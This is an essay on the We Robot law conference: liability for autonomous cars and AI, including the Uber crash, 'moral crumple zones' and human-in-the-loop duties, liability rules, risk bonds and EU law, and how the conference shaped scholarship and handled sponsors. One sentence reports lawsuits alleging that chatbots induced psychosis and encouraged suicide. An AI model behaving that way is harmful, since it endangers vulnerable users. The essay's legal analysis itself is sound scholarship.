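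The idea came up again at We Robot in 2018, after an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. A safety driver was at the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

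The driver is a less clear example of a crumple zone than the operators at Three Mile Island. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But they also found that the software had detected the victim 5.6 seconds before impact and was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had done too little about safety drivers' tendency to stop paying attention. The company paid to settle with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash, while the driver was convicted of a crime. In the workshop case, too, the family's lawyers would probably pursue the company, because a safety driver could not afford the damages for a death.

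### Giving the human a real job

Rebecca Crootof, who had been Elish's discussant, returned to the problem in *Humans in the Loop*, a paper for the 2022 conference written with two other law professors, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. They argue that adding a person can make an automated system worse. Policymakers who worry about an algorithm's mistakes often require a human to check its decisions, assuming that the pair will combine the strengths of both. The three call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

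The assumption fails because combining a person with a machine creates new weaknesses. People lose concentration when they watch a machine that nearly always works, and lose skills they no longer use. Some approve whatever the machine recommends, while others override it when it is right. Taking back control also takes time. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres each second, so it travels more than 40 metres in the three seconds a safety driver might need to look up and understand the situation.

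Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to decide first what the person is there to do, such as correct errors, stop the machine in an emergency, explain decisions to the people affected or slow the process down. Each job needs different support. Someone who must stop a car needs training, an early warning and a working brake, while someone who must explain a visa refusal needs access to the reasons. Regulators should then assess the person and the machine as one system.

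Without such support, a legal duty to supervise can make the crumple zone worse. An article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology warns that a regulator who requires oversight that no human can reliably perform is in effect requiring a breach of duty. In the cyclist case, a court should therefore ask whether the driver was looking at the road, but also how much warning the car gave and how long the company had left the driver watching.

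### What autonomous weapons make necessary

In another paper for the 2012 conference, later published as *Asleep at the Switch?*, Kerr and Szilagyi considered the question of control in war. The laws of war protect civilians and allow only force that serves a military need. Kerr and Szilagyi argue that autonomous weapons change what counts as necessary, because commanders judge necessity by what their forces can do. Lawyers usually assume that the rules work the same way whatever the weapon. But robots make possible a raid that would otherwise have killed too many of a commander's own soldiers. Once such raids are routine, commanders may come to see them as necessary, and so use more force even though the written rule hasn't changed.

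This is a prediction about how commanders will behave, and they could also do the opposite. A robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself, so a commander who could send one might find it harder to justify killing. Which effect is stronger will depend on the orders armies give.

The standard of reasonable care in civilian law can shift in a similar way. If most new cars brake automatically for cyclists, a maker that leaves the feature out looks careless, which helps the family. But if people come to see a certain number of deaths as a normal part of autonomous transport, judges may accept a risk they would once have found unreasonable.

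### Balloons and railways

At the 2026 conference, Veronica Paternolli and Calo looked to nineteenth-century liability law for guidance. According to net.wars' *The railway and the balloon* (2026), American courts held balloonists strictly liable because nobody could control where a balloon came down. In *Guille v. Swan*, a New York case from 1822, a balloonist who landed in a garden had to pay even for the vegetables trampled by the crowd that followed him in. Railways disrupted life far more but were more predictable, and they were liable only for negligence. The cyclist's family would have to prove only that the car caused the death under the balloon rule, but would also have to prove carelessness under the railway rule.

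A company with a large fleet of autonomous cars can estimate how many serious crashes it will have next year, but not where or why each one will happen. Whether the Uber crash was foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. Few people could have predicted exactly how the software would misread a woman pushing a bicycle, but anyone could have predicted that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk.

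Abungu (2026) addresses this problem in negligence claims over AI agents. He proposes that courts use broad categories that favour victims when deciding whether a company owed a duty of care, and consider the detailed facts later, when deciding whether the company was careless and whether the harm was too remote. That seems a sensible compromise, since a company could not avoid a duty by describing the accident so narrowly that nobody could have foreseen it.

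Scholars disagree about which rule is gaining support. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) describes a "growing chorus" for strict liability and opposes applying it to all AI, as if every program were as dangerous as dynamite or a lion. The legal scholar Anat Lior, who favours strict liability, said in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that her position was unpopular. The balloon rule may also be temporary. Hubbard notes that American courts are less likely to call an activity abnormally dangerous once it is common, so the first autonomous cars in a city could face a stricter rule than later ones.

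Paternolli and Calo argue that companies that want to be judged under the more lenient rule, negligence, should use agentic AI to relieve people of "sludge" instead of displacing jobs and accumulating wealth. Sludge is the chores that companies have spent decades passing to their customers, such as retrieving bank statements and proving to websites that they are human.

This treats the negligence rule as a benefit that companies should earn, worth $100 per car in the invented example above. However, victims provide that benefit, and they may not be the people who are spared the chores. The cyclist's family, for example, gains nothing from a faster way to get a bank statement. Grossman also doubts that companies would keep their side of the bargain, because web browsers and search engines came with similar promises and ended up serving their owners.

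### Who can best bear the loss

The simplest argument for strict liability is that a large company, unlike a family, can spread the cost of a death across thousands of sales. Hubbard thinks injury law is a poor form of insurance. Someone would still have to decide which accidents count, for example if a cyclist had ridden through a red light. If the aim is to compensate everyone, he prefers no-fault insurance that pays victims directly, because it costs less to run than lawsuits.

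In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes a scheme like workers' compensation for certain kinds of AI. An agency would award fixed benefits, and victims could no longer sue under state law for the harms covered. If the scheme included autonomous cars, the cyclist's family would be more certain of payment but could not ask a jury for more. Logue would keep ordinary liability for financial and legal AI, where the developer or adviser may be best able to prevent bad advice.

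Gleb Papyshev, Sara Migliorini and Keith Jin Deng Chan want investors to bear some of the loss. Under their proposal for AI risk bonds, a developer sells a bond and places the investors' money in escrow. If a harmful event defined in advance occurs, the money goes to victims. Otherwise the investors get it back with a premium. Independent auditors rate the developer's safety practices, and investors demand a higher return from developers they consider riskier.

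If a safe investment returns *r* for each dollar and the chance of losing everything is *p*, a risk-neutral investor needs a return *R* such that (1 − *p*)*R* = *r*. When the safe interest rate is 4%, a 1% chance of loss raises the required rate to about 5%, and a 5% chance raises it to about 9.5%. The three scholars use a fuller model in which investors dislike risk and so demand a higher return. In that model, developers can borrow more cheaply if they make their systems safer or disclose enough to make investors less uncertain about the danger.

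The bonds would help if a disaster bankrupted the developer, because the money would already be set aside. They are less suited to one cyclist's death, because the developer chooses the event that triggers payment and would probably choose something much larger. Investors in the bond would lose the money, so the developer would be affected mainly when it next needed to borrow. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) makes a similar proposal focused on extreme risks, which suit the bonds better.

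### The law in December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Manufacturers are also responsible for defects that arise while they still control the product, for instance through updates.

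The directive also helps claimants prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, or its link to the injury, once the claimant shows that it is likely. This addresses part of Millar and Kerr's problem. But a manufacturer can usually still escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The European Commission has also withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

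The cyclist's family might not need the new rules. In Germany, the registered keeper of a car is generally liable for injuries from its operation without proof of fault, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. The insurer can then argue with the manufacturer about the software.

The United States has no comparable federal rule, so the family would rely mainly on state law. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Seven families sued AI developers under existing law that November, according to AI Frontiers, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide.

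## What the conference has changed in legal scholarship

The best sign that We Robot has shaped scholarship is that two of its discussants later wrote about the problems they had discussed there. In 2012 Froomkin was the discussant for Millar and Kerr's paper on expert robots, which proposed no liability rule. "When AIs Outperform Doctors," which he later wrote with Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau, warns that malpractice law could push doctors to rely too heavily on diagnostic software. In 2016 Crootof was the discussant for Elish's paper on how people take the blame for machines. Six years later she, Kaminski and Price brought to the conference "Humans in the Loop," a paper on what lawmakers should do about that problem.

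These scholars might have taken up the same topics anyway. Kerr, for one, had already written about expert robots. But a discussant has to study someone else's argument closely enough to criticise it in public, and that could plausibly lead to a paper of their own.

### The two *Robot Law* books

Most of *Robot Law* (2016), edited by Calo, Froomkin and Kerr, came from the first four conferences, according to Stanford CIS's *Robot Law, book review*. Its 14 chapters cover basic concepts, responsibility for harm, the social meaning of robots, law enforcement and war. The publisher's chapter list and the 2012 We Robot programme show that eight of the first meeting's twelve papers became chapters, and that a ninth chapter grew out of a work-in-progress talk on robot ethics.

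In another chapter, Lisa Shay and colleagues report an experiment in which they asked programmers to automate the enforcement of a speed limit using the same driving data. The programs issued very different numbers of tickets, depending partly on whether the programmers followed the letter of the law or its intent. A lawyer could have predicted some disagreement, but the experiment needed programmers to show how much of it ends up in the code.

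Thomasen replaced Kerr as an editor for *Robot Law: Volume II* (2025). Its contributors came "predominantly" from We Robot, according to the University of Miami's *Professor A. Michael Froomkin edits second volume of Robot Law*. The 11 chapters cover subjects such as robot rights, deceptive robots, robot referees, AI authorship and drone privacy. The longest, by Cynthia Khoo, is 92 pages on the harm that online platforms' algorithms do to marginalised communities.

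Martin Holohan, reviewing the second volume in the European Journal of Risk Regulation in 2025, wrote that the first dealt with more foundational questions, while the second turns to robots that are already part of society and can in some respects act without obvious human decisions. He also found that each of its four sections is meant to build on the one before. The book is arranged by theme, however, and several chapters had been in print for years. Hartzog's dates from 2015, Elish's from 2019, and Birhane and van Dijk's from 2020. The selection therefore shows which papers the editors thought had lasted, but not how those papers first found readers.

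The University of Miami's repository lists 57 citations for the first volume, based on a count by the tracking service PlumX. That is about four per chapter, modest for a book meant to define a field. The figure probably understates the use of the research, because several chapters also appeared as journal articles, which scholars may cite instead.

### Four papers after their sessions

| Paper | At We Robot | Journal |
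|---|---|---|
| Calo, "Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw" | 2014 | California Law Review, 2015 |
| Hartzog, "Unfair and Deceptive Robots" | 2015 | Maryland Law Review, 2015 |
| Elish, "Moral Crumple Zones" | 2016 | Engaging Science, Technology, and Society, 2019 |
| Crootof, Kaminski and Price, "Humans in the Loop" | 2022 | Vanderbilt Law Review, 2023 |

The date for Calo's paper is partly inferred. Calo wrote about the draft in March 2014, and an Ars Technica report, excerpted in Robohub's *As human laws grapple with robots, there are no easy answers* on 7 April 2014, quotes him presenting the argument "at the conference", which was almost certainly We Robot. Balkin rejected the idea that robots have essential qualities, but still called Calo's account "destined to be the starting point for much future research". Because Balkin was a critic, his praise is better evidence of influence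 than a publisher's would be, though it was a prediction.

*Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (Hartzog 2015) argues that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, should protect people who buy robots because it can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A robot dog that begs for an upgrade might never make a false statement, so the unfairness test could matter more.

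Hartzog's proposal competes with Calo's Federal Robotics Commission, and recordings kept by the University of Washington School of Law list the two men together in the 2015 session. Kaminski, reviewing the proposal in Jotwell, notes a practical point in Hartzog's favour, that creating a new agency is difficult. Hartzog's article came out the same year, so the discussion may have come too late to change much. He kept working on the problem, and *Promises, Promises* (Gunawan, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, found that social robots vary widely in how they communicate their intelligent features and supposed benefits. An agency applying the deception test would need to know what buyers had been led to expect.

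Elish's paper took the longest to develop. Elish posted a version online in April 2016 and was still revising it in March 2019. Teachers soon began using it, and H2O's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (Fall 2020)* (2020), an online course book, includes it. The conference returned to the idea in 2018 and 2025. Of the four papers, this one probably gained most from We Robot, because its central phrase gave lawyers and engineers a short name for a problem both recognised.

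"Humans in the Loop" is the newest of the four, and its three authors all appear among the 2022 speakers in University of Washington School of Law's *Coming This Fall* (2022). Two of them returned as discussants in 2023, when they could apply their argument to other people's drafts. Price discussed a paper on errors by robot surgeons, and Kaminski was the discussant for a session on the EU's AI Act.

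### Kristen Thomasen's path

Thomasen's career shows how the conference can support a scholar over many years. In 2012, on a panel moderated by Calo, she presented a paper on whether robot-assisted interrogation is constitutional, which became a chapter of *Robot Law*. She joined the governance panel in 2015 and spoke again in 2022, while at the University of British Columbia. In 2023 she was a committee member and the discussant for a session on safety.

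By 2025 Thomasen held the Chair in Law, Robotics and Society at Windsor, and she hosted and chaired the conference there. She also co-wrote one of its papers, on AI-generated images of children in medical care. *Volume II*, which she co-edited, appeared a few weeks later and included her chapter on drones and privacy. In We Robot's *WeRobot 2026* (2026), the Berlin organisers thanked her as an adviser.

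Szilagyi followed a similar route, from co-author in 2012 to prizewinner in 2025. AJung Moon presented unfinished work at the first meeting and was an author and a discussant at the fourteenth. These careers are good evidence that the conference retains participants, but we can learn little from them about people who came once and left. An academic who is good enough to chair a conference might also have done well without We Robot.

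### Would they have written the papers anyway?

Most of these scholars had other places to test their ideas. Calo (2015) thanks audiences at Yale Law School and elsewhere for helping with his cyberlaw paper. The Privacy Law Scholars Conference, which began in 2008, is like We Robot in having someone other than the author open the discussion of each paper. Calo, Hartzog, Kaminski and Richards write about privacy, so they could get much the same kind of criticism there before We Robot existed.

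Europe developed its own work on robot law at the same time. The EU-funded RoboLaw project started in March 2012, a month before the first We Robot, and published guidelines for regulators in 2014. Anand (2025) reviewed *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human-Robot Interaction*, an 888-page collection separate from the *Robot Law* books. One of its editors, Ugo Pagallo, co-wrote a paper for the Berlin conference. The field would clearly exist without We Robot, although it might have had fewer engineers.

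Much of the praise also comes from people with a stake in the work. Edward Elgar, which published both books, calls the first a "field-defining look" and the second a "field-defining examination". Teresa Scassa, whose endorsement appears on the page for the second volume, was a discussant in Windsor the month before it came out. Froomkin founded and edits Jotwell, which published the reviews of Hartzog's article and of Richards and Smart's paper. Favourable reviews are to be expected there, since its full title is *The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)*.

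The praise may still be sincere, since in a small field the people best qualified to judge a paper often know its author. But independent evidence would have to come from outside the group. For example, researchers could compare how often other scholars cited narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected papers over the next five years. If the accepted papers were cited much more, the conference probably helped them, but if the rejected papers were cited just as often, it mostly selected work that would have succeeded anyway.

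### Influence on law and policy

Judges rely mainly on statutes and earlier decisions, and a case such as the prosecution of the Uber safety driver can end in a guilty plea without a court having to settle any theory of robots. It was therefore never likely that every robotics case would refer to the first book, although the philosopher Patrick Lin wrote in his endorsement that he would be surprised if any in the next decade did not.

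Policy has been part of the conference's purpose from the start, and the Berlin organisers promised a platform for discussing "current and future AI and robotics policy". Policymakers have attended, including at one of the Stanford meetings, according to Stanford Law School. Their presence shows that the ideas reached them, but not that anyone changed a rule as a result. Congress has not adopted the group's most ambitious American proposal, Calo's federal commission.

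A later law's resemblance to a paper is weak evidence that the paper influenced it. The EU's new product liability rules resemble Chopra's 2012 suggestion about easier proof, but the European Parliament had called for civil liability rules on robots in 2017, after years of European research, so the EU could have reached the idea independently. Stronger evidence would be a document such as an official report that adopts a proposal and cites the paper it came from. Course books and academic citations show only that teachers and scholars use the work.

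### From robots to AI software

The conference's subject has changed a great deal. The table groups papers from the first and most recent editions based on their titles and, where accounts of the sessions give them, their main examples. It omits the three 2012 talks that had no discussant.

| Subject | 2012 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with bodies | **9:** robots in general, injuries, social robots, sex robots, robot interrogation, and four papers on military robots | **5:** public safety robots, environmental rules, social robots in Japan, new laws of robotics, robot ownership |
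| Both, or hard to classify | **3:** automated law enforcement, machine agency, expert robots | **4:** right to repair, intention in "posthuman agents", automated apple picking, synthetic voices |
| AI software | **0** | **6:** risk bonds, negligence and agentic AI, the hidden rules of AI models, audits, resistance to AI, language models and legal interpretation |

Some of these choices are debatable, but even if every doubtful paper counts as a robot paper, the share of robot papers falls from twelve of twelve in 2012 to nine of fifteen in 2026. AI appears in eight of the 2026 titles and none of the 2012 titles.

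The change has not been steady. By the same method, only three of the 14 papers in Windsor in 2025 were clearly about machines with bodies, and ten were about software or data. The Berlin conference was therefore a partial return to robots.

The early work arguably simply carried over to AI. Millar and Kerr's main example in 2012 was Watson, whose physical form did not matter. Elish's argument applies to anyone who has to approve a program's output. The University of Washington's *Robotics and the law* (2015) quotes Calo's prediction that "cyberlaw will think of what people can do to control code", which describes much of the Berlin programme. Huntington's prizewinning paper on AI companions also continues an old We Robot subject. According to net.wars' *Predatory inclusion*, she used family law to find analogies for harms such as emotional abuse, isolation and addiction. Darling responded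 that people think they are talking to a chatbot when they are talking to a company.

The other reading is that We Robot has lost what set it apart. Plenty of conferences would welcome a paper on language models and legal interpretation, but few would know what to do with one on delivery robots that block pavements. Moon uses "incops", short for "incidentally co-present", for people who have to share space with a robot they never chose to use. Adeline Schneider's study of delivery robots, which net.wars also describes, found that white men tended to worry more about damage to the robot, while other people were more concerned about communication, safety, security and the data it collected. Designers who test a robot only with its customers would miss many of these concerns.

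Both readings are partly right. The work on blame and deception has carried over well because it was always about how companies and users behave. The work on shared physical space has no obvious equivalent in software, and a conference dominated by AI models would have less room for it. Engineers still contribute, however, and co-wrote at least two papers in 2012 and at least two in 2026.

### Criticism of companies, and their money

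The tone has changed along with the subject. Grossman wrote after the Windsor meeting that We Robot's early enthusiasm for robots faded as big data and generative AI arrived. She thought robots and AI now appeared as "something being done to us". The workshop ended its main programme with a panel called "Resisting Technofascism", which attacked the kind of AI that giant companies promote.

The artist Marc Ngui turned the panel into a zine, a small illustrated magazine. Thomasen told Elliott that academic journals can feel inaccessible and that the zine was for anyone who wanted to think about how "big tech and politics are intersecting in North America". The zine had a wider audience and a more openly political purpose than the conference had in 2012, when the organisers were trying to get lawyers and engineers to talk to each other.

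Hartzog's views changed in the same way. In 2015 he wanted an existing agency to apply its existing powers to robots. In the paper he brought to Windsor, he and three colleagues called for tougher AI regulation and an outright ban on some systems. He said there that if he rewrote it, he would acknowledge that some governments, as well as Silicon Valley, see AI as a tool for destroying institutions. Before the Berlin meeting, the organisers held a webinar on his and Jessica Silbey's argument that AI itself erodes expertise and isolates people from each other.

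Technology companies have helped pay for the conference. Microsoft gave at least $15,000 in 2016, according to We Robot's sponsors page. In 2019 the organizers thanked Microsoft, Google X and Intel, along with universities and other donors, and said the event could not take place without its sponsors. Microsoft sponsored the conference again in 2021 and 2023, joined in 2023 by Boston Dynamics. That year's workshop met at the Boston Dynamics AI Institute, and Marc Raibert, the institute's head, helped welcome participants.

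The 2023 programme on Boston University School of Law's page also included "Regulating Police Robots", an awkward subject for a sponsor whose robot dogs some police forces use. This is some evidence that sponsors did not control the agenda, and anonymous abstracts make it harder to favour sponsors' friends. Sponsors could still influence research earlier, if scholars who hope for company funding avoid certain subjects, and the programme would not show which papers went unwritten for that reason.

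Sponsors get access to scholars. In its appeal for partners in Berlin, We Robot invited companies and law firms to "get to know the leading research scholars" from North America and Europe. That may be useful to a company even if it never influences a paper.
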